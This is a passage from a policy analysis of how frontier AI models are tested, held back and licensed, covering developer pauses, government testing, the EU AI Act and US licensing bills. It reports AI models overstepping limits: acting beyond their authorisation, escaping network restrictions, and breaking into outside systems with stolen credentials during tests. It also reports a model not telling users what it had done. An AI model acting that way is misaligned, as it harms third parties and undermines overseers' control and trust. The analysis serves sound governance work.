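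Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, an improvement that OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done.

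OpenAI therefore refused to release a commercially important product although no outside authority had to approve it. This is good evidence that a developer can do so, but poor evidence of how often developers do, because outsiders usually hear about a refusal only if the company announces it or someone leaks it. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny that month because of its models' behaviour in earlier tests, so another incident after release would have been especially embarrassing.

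Release decisions also don't cover how a company uses a model internally. On September 20, an OpenAI research model (not GPT-6.1 Astra) that was supposed to train offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

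### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on November 30 that pre-training (the first stage of training) of its next frontier model would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions). It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

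Some headlines described a separate measure, a pause in releases. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had recently updated its leading Mythos and Fable models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, describes a narrower hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse filters.

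Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. But the post also contains the best evidence that the delay is real. In an official filing on October 26, before its initial public offering, Anthropic told investors that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement in such a filing could bring legal penalties, so Anthropic has a reason to tell the truth about the delay. The filing doesn't show whether the company used the time well.

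Anthropic seems to have addressed the risk of weight theft at the right point, before the weights exist, even though no licensing authority required it to. But the company also decides when its security is good enough to start the training run, so it is both the applicant and the authoriser.

Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During those two weeks, staff may not use the model for research into making later models more capable. They may use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use, but Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research belongs in each category. The wait will achieve little unless someone uses the two weeks to test the model.

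### Outside evaluators with access but no veto

In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of the internal teams that assess risk. They could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

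These evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and training methods, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI later made the same commitment. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

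An evaluator who can publish findings but can't block a release is closer to a back-check, which tests the accuracy of earlier work, than to a reviewer, so Anthropic's staff have little reason to review less carefully. The evaluators' independence depends largely on who chooses them and who can end their access. If the developer does both, they will have some of the same reasons to report favourably as the pollution auditors whom factories in Gujarat used to hire.

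### Government tests that companies can decline

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models for the US Commerce Department. In spring 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers see what the underlying model can do. If testers find a problem, any improvement the developer makes under the agreements is voluntary.

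OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the center concentrates on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons, and that it has no permanent legal standing. One director, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about ties to the company, which was in a dispute with the administration at the time. A developer in such a dispute might reasonably wonder whether the government would judge its models on the test results alone.

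The White House's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second route. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to select for early access.

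An earlier draft of the order set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The same article quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning that such arrangements could let an administration use its influence against companies it has quarrelled with.

The order limits government testing to 30 days and gives the testers no power to refuse a model, even if they find a serious fault. If they haven't finished by day 30, the company can go ahead. This makes the review weaker than deemed approval, under which a regulator can refuse an application until the deadline passes.

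Outsiders also know little about how the tests work. The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework, but it did not release the document or say how it would measure models or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the cyber tests themselves secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The procedure is less sensitive, and unless officials publish it, outsiders cannot tell whether they take the full 30 days or clear models with little review.

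On September 29, Trump met AI executives and said that several companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of their work. The accord may lead to more testing, but it gives outside reviewers no legal power to stop a release. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

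### Export controls as an unofficial veto

The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. This limit applies only to that section, so officials keep the powers they have under other laws. The government used one of those powers in June.

According to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies protested that the government had asked for more than the safety problems justified.

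These cases support the Center for American Progress's argument that the administration licenses models in practice. The government got one company to withdraw two models and another to alter a third. Unlike under a formal licensing system, developers have no published standard to meet and can't tell beforehand whether officials will intervene. PYMNTS reports that technology companies saw the administration's approach as inconsistent, and that the White House was considering a separate regulator partly in response.

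An unpredictable veto could lead a developer to test more, because withdrawing a model after launch is costly. But the companies' protests suggest that they saw the dispute as a disagreement over standards, and a developer that expects such reversals may study officials' preferences instead of looking for faults. PYMNTS reports only the companies' view of whether the government's response was proportionate, so it's unclear whether the government had found something they had missed.

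### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold, so the notice can be due before training ends.

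The Commission does not approve the model before release. It can demand documents, test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to add safeguards. It can also restrict the model's sale or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also promised to send the Commission a safety report on each of these models, normally before release. The Commission doesn't have to respond, but a developer can't treat its silence as approval, because the Commission may re-examine the report after an accident.

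The Commission's powers, like the market authorities' checks on high-risk systems, are closer to a check after release than to a second approval, so they should give developers less reason to relax than another approval would. But a model may already have done damage by the time the Commission acts. The powers are new, and it is too early to tell how thoroughly the Commission's staff will use them.

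### Tests that reached other people's computers

A model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. In 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems, mostly during tests of cyber skills. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the announcements.

| Developer | Announced | Who was affected | Account given |
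|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 21 | Hugging Face, an AI company | Its AI used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers |
| Anthropic | July 30 | Three organisations it did not name | It found the intrusions when it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs |
| Meta | August 5 | One company | A "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, an outside firm, gave the model access to the internet |
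| Google | September 18 | Three companies, in May | The model guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in two |

Only Meta's account mentions an outside tester, Irregular, and it doesn't establish who was at fault. A misconfiguration "during" Irregular's testing could have been Irregular's mistake, or it could have come from instructions or software that Meta supplied. Google's account explains that the model got in through a weak password, but not why a model under test could reach a real company.

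OpenAI accepted that its own AI had attacked Hugging Face. In his September essay, Infobae reports, Amodei wrote that similar but less serious incidents at Anthropic arose partly because the company had not filtered out all its faulty training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns. If he is right, better network settings would have fixed only part of the problem, because training also affected how the model behaved when it found a way out.

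Developers and outside testers can easily leave a gap between their duties. The tester usually controls the computers on which a test runs, and the developer usually knows more about what the model might try, so each could believe that the other had confirmed that the test was cut off from the internet. If neither did, each can still truthfully say that it did its own part. Naming one person who must confirm the isolation before each test would address this. The developer could also monitor the test for outside connections, as a check that doesn't depend on the tester's settings.

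In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei proposes as a general rule that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, that responsibility should follow fault, and that obeying safety legislation should not protect a company from liability. This rule works well if a court can establish who was careless. If it can't, splitting the damages between developer and tester would weaken the care that both take, as in Holmström's analysis of teams. Detailed records of who configured each test would therefore make the rule work better.

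Even identifying the developer can be hard. On September 28, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the agents' tactics resembled those of earlier OpenAI agents, but it did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

Anthropic says it is improving its training environments, and it presented embedded evaluators partly as a response to the Hugging Face attack. According to Rai, OpenAI has been reviewing its newer models' behaviour in tests and has warned that it may find more incidents. KTVU's list includes no procedural changes at Meta or Google.

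Reviews of old test records check the work of the people who ran the tests. Anthropic's review found three victims that nobody seems to have reported. Almost everything in such records is harmless, so the staff who read them face the same difficulty as the inspectors in the circuit-board experiment. The public depends on companies to disclose what they find. Google disclosed its incidents about four months after they happened, following an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

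### Whether companies test less when the government also tests

Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that the government center's expertise complements the company's internal testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. This suggests that Microsoft doesn't intend to replace its own tests, though a company that planned to test less would be unlikely to announce it. Neither Crampton's comment nor the center's announcement compares how much any developer tested before and after an agreement, so they provide no evidence on whether developers now test less.

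OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that at least one company in the programme still ran tests strict enough to stop a launch. But those tests checked whether the model stayed within its instructions and reported honestly. The government center concentrates on weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI had little reason to expect it to catch these faults. Any decline in the strictness of company testing would be more likely for cyber or biological dangers, which the government also tests for.

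Voluntary testing is a weak guide to what a veto would do. In the effort model with k at 0.8, a developer working alone catches 80 per cent of faults. If government testers catch half of all faults and the developer fixes everything they report, its own effort falls to 40 per cent. If it fixes only half of what they report, its effort falls to 60 per cent, because the faults it ignores still cause harm. Under a veto, the developer would have to fix every reported fault or give up the release, so it would probably rely on the government more than it does under voluntary testing. The companies that volunteer may also be more careful than others, which would hide some of the drop in effort.

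The existing agreements could still provide evidence of whether developers are relying on the government to find faults. Each developer could submit its own results for cyber and biological risks before the government shared any findings. Officials could then calculate the share of government-found faults that the developer had already reported. If that share fell over several generations of models while the government's tests stayed equally demanding, it would suggest that the developer had begun to leave the testing to the government.

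## Proposals for licensing frontier AI, tested against the evidence

Several proposals would give an authority outside the developer the legal power to stop a frontier model. They differ on who examines the model first, who can refuse it, what each must decide, what happens if an authority is late, and who is accountable for a mistaken approval.

The table applies these five questions to three proposals with detailed texts. *Certified Safe* adapts aircraft certification to AI. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, would create three licences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would rely on private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

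| | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines first | A federal regulator and its board, before training | A national AI regulator, before training | A private verifier that the developer hires |
| Who can refuse | The same board, at every stage | The regulator; a security board can also order a shutdown | Nobody before release; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency |
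| What they decide | Before training, whether forecasts and security are sound; afterwards, whether the model meets a list of requirements | Whether risk plans, data-centre controls and intended uses are acceptable | The verifier judges the developer's risk controls; the Secretary judges whether a catastrophe is imminent |
| If an authority is late | The developer waits | The developer waits | The developer can release the model anyway |
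| Who answers for a false approval | The developer can lose its certificate or pay a fine | The developer can lose its licences or face prosecution | The verifier can lose its licence, but is immune from most lawsuits |

### A standard written while the model trains

*Certified Safe* divides approval into successive stages, with the same agency and usually the same board deciding at each one. A developer first reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the regulator normally appoints a board of its own officials and independent experts in machine learning. The board can also take on a smaller project with unusual features.

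The developer then applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its data, sets out a timetable, and forecasts the model's abilities at several checkpoints. It must also show that its safety measures and data centres are good enough for a model with those abilities. The board concentrates on the forecasts because they determine how much protection the training run needs.

During training, the developer tests the model at each checkpoint. If the results fall outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to improve its security. The board can pause the run in extreme cases, such as when a model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training. It can also pause the run if the revised forecasts would probably not have won permission originally.

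This last rule is a good defence against sunk costs, since under it the board decides as if the developer hadn't yet spent the money. A pause can also save money, since a developer that stops a $900 million run after a third of the computation has roughly $600 million left for another project.

The forecasts would also leave a record for judging the first decision. If a model turns out far more capable than expected, the developer made a poor forecast and the board accepted it. The developer has a reason to be accurate, because forecasting too high means paying for unnecessary protection and forecasting too low risks a pause, but the process gives the board no comparable reason. A regulator could easily publish how often each board's accepted forecasts proved wrong, although a board that assessed unusually novel models would look worse than it deserved.

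While the model trains, the regulator and developer write two documents together. The regulator is mainly responsible for the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model must meet before release. The developer leads the writing of a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each requirement.

*Certified Safe* proposes that these requirements be as precise as those for aircraft, where emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after a crash landing. A comparable AI requirement might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a test of bias. The regulator could add special conditions for unusual models, as the aviation regulator did 32 times for the Airbus A380. For example, if a model turns out during training to be capable of using the internet by itself, it might have to follow websites' instructions to automated visitors.

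A combined nuclear licence fixes the criteria before construction, but the certification basis would be finished around the end of training or somewhat later. By then the developer has spent most of its money, and both sides know which tests the model is likely to fail. Officials who want to avoid a refusal can leave out those requirements instead of excusing a failed test. The money already spent would then influence the standard, even though the final decision could look strict.

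To limit this, the regulator could let the board add requirements freely once training has begun but make it publish a reason for removing or weakening one. *Certified Safe* expects federal regulations to include standard requirements, which would provide a starting point. It suggests that early versions may need to rely more on general principles, so the board would have the most room to negotiate while it was still inexperienced.

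Once training ends, the developer runs the planned experiments and the regulator checks the results. Its officials have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments. *Certified Safe* suggests they consider keeping the choice of sample secret.

If the model fails a requirement, the developer can supply more evidence, change the model or narrow its intended use. A model that isn't safe enough for the public might still be acceptable for use by a few trained staff. If everything is satisfactory, the board issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may use the model. Any other use is illegal. Inspections and tests continue after release, and the regulator can suspend the certificate.

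Officials who allowed a project to start may be reluctant to refuse it at the end, as with the Pentagon's approval of autonomous weapons. One or two new board members at the final stage would reduce this problem, though they would need some time to learn the case.

### What permission to train entitles a developer to

A developer with permission to train may argue that it has earned permission to release. The certification basis would strengthen this argument, because a regulator that agrees to it accepts that a model meeting every requirement is ready for release. The board does hold a final meeting to judge the model as a whole, but if it found a danger that the requirements didn't cover, the developer could say that its model had passed every required test.

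Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether US law would allow the government to approve training and release. They think that it probably would if Congress passed a new law, and that objections based on fair procedure would be minor. However, they advise regulators to define a developer's entitlement to develop a model, including when it begins.

In a two-stage regime, the law could state that permission to train gives no right to release. This wouldn't remove the pressure to approve a finished model, but it would remove one legal reason to give in. It would also make investors more careful about funding doubtful training runs. They would be more reluctant to fund sound ones too, so the regulator should still explain as early as possible what it expects to require.

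Mark and Scher also warn that American agencies may make rules too slowly for AI. If general rules are out of date, a regime might depend on requirements negotiated for each model. That would make it more important to record who agreed to a requirement and who later removed it.

### Three licences and an automatic approval

ControlAI would make the US government's AI institute an independent regulator with three kinds of licence. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The developer would have to show how it would manage risks and shut the model down if they became unacceptable.

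Data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need a compute licence. They would have to track their hardware and know who their customers are. A centre at this limit would take a little over three years to complete a training run at the 10²⁵ threshold, and ten of them working together would take about four months. The compute licence would therefore cover many centres that couldn't carry out a large run alone, and their operators could help the regulator notice a run that a developer had spread across several sites.

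The data-centre inspector checks who is using the chips, while the training examiner checks whether a particular project is safe, so neither can leave its work to the other. The inspector could also find projects that never applied for a training licence, which a second examination of the same application could not do.

The application licence would be for companies that build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for and which sectors would use it. Approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to an existing licence and the model had no significant new capabilities.

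Automatic approval saves much repeated work, but someone has to decide whether a product is similar to one already approved. If the applicant decides, it controls which cases the regulator examines, as the NIH controlled which pathogen research was reviewed. For example, a company could describe a tool that searches for weaknesses in software as another programming assistant. The regulator could check a random sample of these claims, which would take much less work than examining every product.

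It is also unclear when anyone would test the finished model. The training licence comes before the model exists, and the application licence concerns its uses. ControlAI would separately forbid anyone to deploy a system without a robust safety case, but the proposal doesn't explain which licence decision would settle whether the safety case is good enough. An official handling applications might reasonably assume that a "licensed model" had already passed such a test.

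Some products would also need approval from their sector's regulator. A chatbot that gives medical advice might go to the AI regulator and then to the FDA. This works if the FDA asks whether the advice is medically sound and the AI regulator asks whether the underlying model is dangerous. But both might miss a model whose medical advice is good in ordinary conversations and becomes harmful after long ones, because each could see that problem as the other's responsibility.

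A second version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, written for countries in general, adds penalties for developers that break its prohibitions. The regulator could pursue these developers criminally, take away their licences and delete their systems. Neither version describes any consequence for an official who wrongly grants a licence.

Both versions would prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in Congress, also starts from a prohibition, as its title indicates. A ban still needs a first examiner, because someone has to judge before training whether a planned model would be prohibited. The examiner has to rely on a forecast, and so might be tempted to let training begin and review the model later. Waiting is especially risky under a ban, because the law is meant to prevent such a model from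 being built at all.

### Where approval of drugs is a poor guide

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) describe the conditions that make approval work for drugs. A drug is a definite molecule. Regulators know which companies are developing drugs, can see that a trial is taking place, and know many of the injuries to look for. A large medical insurance market also makes it hard to sell an unapproved drug unnoticed.

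Frontier AI differs in most of these respects. Customers can change an approved model, and a company that offers a changed version to the public may know much less about it than the original developer does. If one authority approves the developer's model and another approves the customer's product, the second authority may have too little information to do anything except trust the first.

AI systems are also harder to test. Carpenter and Ezell compare attempts to make a model misbehave with the stress tests banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Two agencies using the same economic scenarios would have made the same mistake, so a second AI authority would need its own list of dangers.

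The two agencies would also need to see what the developer has done. Carpenter and Ezell describe cases in which a regulator sees only some of the tests, sees the original model but not a modified one, or doesn't know that a laboratory exists. A second veto doesn't help in any of these cases unless the agency holding it has another way to get information. Banks, by comparison, send regulators hundreds of figures every quarter, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

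Approval could nevertheless make developers test more. Economic models predict that a company will run more experiments when it needs permission, because a regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would. But developers may still leave testing to the government if they don't have to produce the evidence themselves. A drug company that skips a trial gets no approval, whereas a developer whose model goes to government testers could wait for them to find its faults.

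*Certified Safe* follows the drug model on this point. The developer has to prove that it has met each requirement, and officials repeat only a sample of its experiments. This should lead developers to do more testing than they would under a law that has the government do most of it. But developers would design many of the experiments, so officials also need tests of their own.

Wanting future approvals should also give a developer a reason to behave well. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make much of their profit from their newest products, so they want a good reputation with the regulator. AI developers similarly depend on a stream of new models. But this incentive applies only to the developer. The officials who examine its models may also want a good relationship with it, which can make them less willing to refuse approval.

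Drug regulation also shows that companies may not finish the studies they promise to do after approval. Companies agreed to carry out 85 studies on drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, they had met the requirements for only 26. A deployment card that depends on further tests should therefore expire if the developer hasn't done them by a set date.

Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other regulations could make approval more practical for AI. If so, a legislature could start by requiring developers to keep records and report what they find, and let an authority veto systems over dangers it has learned to test for. The legislature would have to accept that an unfamiliar danger might get through in the meantime.

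### Verifiers who can lose their licence

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation. The requirement would apply to companies that in the past three years had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the company's controls against catastrophic risk are adequate, both for released models and for those the company uses internally. It would report to the company and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

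The bill doesn't require anyone to approve a model before release. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners, its offices and people to contact. The developer could file it without showing that any model is safe.

If the verifier recommends a correction, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is enough, and the company must send this opinion to Commerce. Under the bill, companies can be fined up to $1 million a day for ignoring these steps or misrepresenting important facts. The fines may not cover a company that answers honestly but declines the advice, although Commerce could write further rules on when corrections are compulsory.

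Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A verifier that finds an imminent risk of this kind must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. A suspension order takes effect when the developer receives it.

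The 72 hours begin when the verifier determines that the risk is imminent, not when it first suspects a problem. A verifier that doesn't want to upset its client could therefore delay the start by continuing to study the problem. It would be safer to make verifiers report serious suspicions too, without requiring the Secretary to act on them. Commerce would receive more false alarms, but it could also see which verifiers never reported a suspicion.

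The part of the bill most relevant to the authoriser's incentives requires Commerce to write rules under which a verifier loses its licence if models it verified fail to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The verifier can defend itself by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

A verifier can lose its licence for missing a dangerous fault even if Commerce finds the fault before it harms anyone. This resembles the repair in the effort model, which penalises the authoriser for faults that the reviewer catches. The verifier's lead partner must also sign each report, which makes it harder for individuals to treat the work as somebody else's responsibility.

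Commerce can order another assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. It could use this power for back-checks, but the bill doesn't require a regular sample or say that a different verifier must do the work. A verifier that expected Commerce to use the power only after an accident would have less to fear. Commerce could announce that it will reopen a few reports each year, chosen at random, and give them to a competing verifier.

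Other parts of the bill weaken the penalty. A licensed verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct kills or seriously injures someone. Even then, the plaintiff must provide clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that was merely careless might lose its licence, but it wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

Suppose an extra month of testing costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault. If the fault would otherwise lose the verifier its licence, worth $50 million, the testing is worth $500,000 to the verifier, which would skip it if it considered only its own money. If the fault would also cause $1 billion of damage, the testing is worth $10 million to the public.

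There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because few organisations could insure themselves against an epidemic or the failure of an electricity grid, and the scheme wouldn't work if nobody was willing to become a verifier. Congress could instead make careless verifiers liable up to a fixed amount. In the example, the extra month would be worth its cost only if the verifier risked losing at least another $50 million.

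Commerce might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three organisations had one. It would have approved the verifier's methods when it granted the licence, so revoking the licence could draw attention to its own mistake. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence. From those reports, Congress could at least tell whether the threat of revocation was becoming less believable.

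The developer chooses its verifier, as firms in Gujarat originally chose their pollution auditors. Commerce must write rules on conflicts of interest and check that verifiers are independent of the industry. But it doesn't have to assign verifiers at random or pay them from a central fund, so a verifier with no shares in any AI company can still want its client to renew the contract.

Large developers would also need a separate auditor to check each year whether they follow their own safety rules. The verifier mainly judges whether those rules are good enough, but it also has to form a view on whether the developer follows them, and it should do so before reading the auditor's report.

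A diligent verifier may still approve a very risky model, because the test in the bill is whether the expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk. On one reading, a model expected to bring $20 billion of benefits could pass with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The benefits may also grow as more people use the model, which can make it harder to suspend. The FDA faced a similar difficulty with Elevidys, because patients' families had come to depend on it.

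### The November rewrite

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said the pieces of a larger AI package could go to a vote as a single bill in December.

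*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked on the bill with Obernolte, was by then preparing a new version and might proceed without him. The new version would require companies to disclose more safety incidents and would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

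As reported, these changes would give authorities better information but would not create a veto before release. They could still make verifiers more careful, because a fuller record of incidents would expose more of their mistakes. The rewrite would also override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could add a stricter review of its own.

Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version. But bills lapse if they haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. None of the American proposals discussed here has become law.

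### When silence counts as approval

The American AI Security Act would use deemed approval for frontier models, meaning that a developer could deploy a model if the government missed its deadline for reviewing it. The National Security Agency would have 30 days for the review and could take 30 more.

The rule protects developers from an agency that avoids a decision by never finishing its review. Without it, an official who fears blame for wrongly approving a product might keep asking for more tests. The developer would have no refusal to challenge, and the public would go without a useful product without anyone having to explain why.

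Safety suffers when the agency has too much work. Suppose its experts can examine two models thoroughly in 60 days, and five companies apply in the same month. The experts can study two models properly and let the other three through, or examine all five much more briefly. In either case, official figures might show no refusals even if two of the five models were dangerous.

Companies could also exploit the deadline by applying just before a holiday or sending a file so large that it takes weeks to read. The law could pause the deadline while the agency waits for missing information, but then a hesitant official could keep requesting information to gain time. Limiting the agency to one or two pauses would give both sides some protection.

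If the agency runs out of time, responsibility for finding faults goes back to the developer. The developer has the most to gain from release, and it may have done fewer tests because it expected the government to do them. It might learn only on the last day that the agency hadn't finished. The agency should therefore have to warn the developer, perhaps two weeks before the deadline, which questions it won't answer in time. A careful developer could then run tests to answer them itself.

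Deemed approval also makes it hard to hold anyone to account, because no official has to sign it. An official who can't decide about a difficult model may find it easiest to do nothing. Even a conscientious official may feel less responsible for a permission granted automatically when a deadline passed. The law could require a named official to publish what the agency had and hadn't tested whenever that happens.

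In 1962, Congress extended the FDA's deadline for refusing a new drug from 60 days to 180, according to *Certified Safe*. A longer deadline reduces the number of unfinished reviews, but it doesn't change who benefits from them. Sending late cases to a more senior official would change that, because the model would stay off the market until someone made a decision. However, it would also bring back some of the delay that the deadline was meant to prevent.

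The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two US senators introduced in 2025, would require developers to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing an advanced model. As introduced, the bill doesn't make release depend on passing the tests. The department therefore couldn't use a failed test to block a model, whether the model was dangerous or the department was just being strict.

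### Judges and emergency halts

In Anthropic's draft law, a paid evaluator would have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and only a judge could order a halt. The evaluator might report doubtful cases more readily than it would if its own report stopped the model. That would be useful because more of these cases would reach the judge, who could reject the weak ones.

A judge would also be harder for a president to influence than a Commerce official. But judges usually depend on the two sides to explain technical evidence, and the evaluator's report may be most of the government's evidence. If the evaluator has missed the danger, the judge is unlikely to find it. The judge would therefore mainly protect developers from an unjustified halt, and would protect the public only if someone else had tested the system well.

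Delay has opposite effects in this draft and the FRONTIER Act. If a court must order the halt, the model can keep running until the judge acts, so a slow case benefits the developer. An order from the Secretary takes effect immediately, so the model stays halted while the case proceeds. A law could combine the two by letting an official suspend a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for any extension.

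The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security make companies slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. An authority can't use a veto after release if the developer has no quick way to withdraw the model.

If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act, two departments could halt the same model. Either could act if the other failed to. But an official at Homeland Security might assume that Commerce, which receives the verifiers' reports, would act first. The departments could avoid this by agreeing that whichever receives a warning must decide whether to halt the model, then tell the other its decision.

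### An authority that judges other regulators

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that certifies countries, not individual models. National regulators would examine the models in their own country. The organisation would check whether each country's rules and enforcement met an international standard. Member countries would restrict trade in AI products and materials with countries that did not meet the standard.

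This gives a national regulator little reason to relax, because the organisation won't re-examine each model. A careless regulator could also lose its country a lot of trade. But the penalty may be too large to use. Other countries would hesitate to exclude the United States or China over a few badly examined models, so both might discount the threat.

A certificate could also lead other countries to trust a regulator too much. Foreign aviation authorities accepted most of the American findings on the 737 MAX, and countries would presumably accept a certified AI regulator's decisions in the same way. One poor examination could then put a dangerous model on sale in many countries. The organisation could reduce this risk by re-examining some individual models as well as assessing each regulator's rules and procedures.

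### One authority or several

One way to keep examiners from relaxing is to have only one, since it can't rely on a later authority to catch its mistakes and everyone knows whom to blame. But if it fails, no other authority can stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. It might fail because a company wins over its staff or a new government dismisses them.

Suppose a single authority catches 80 per cent of dangerous models, but has a one in five chance of coming under the industry's control, after which it catches none. On average it catches 64 per cent. Now suppose two authorities each relax a little and catch 60 per cent when working properly. If each has the same chance of failing, and they fail independently, together they catch 73 per cent on average.

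The advantage of having two authorities is much smaller if one person can disable both. If the industry always gains control of both at once, they catch only 67 per cent. The Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security all answer to the president, so dividing approval among them gives little protection against a president who wants fewer refusals. Dividing it may still help against ordinary mistakes if the departments run different tests.

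ControlAI proposes a single regulator whose internal structure is meant to protect it. In the American version, several commissioners would leave office at different times and neither party could hold more than a bare majority, which would make sudden political control harder. However, the regulator would depend on fees from the companies it licenses, and the proposal includes no penalty for commissioners who make careless decisions.

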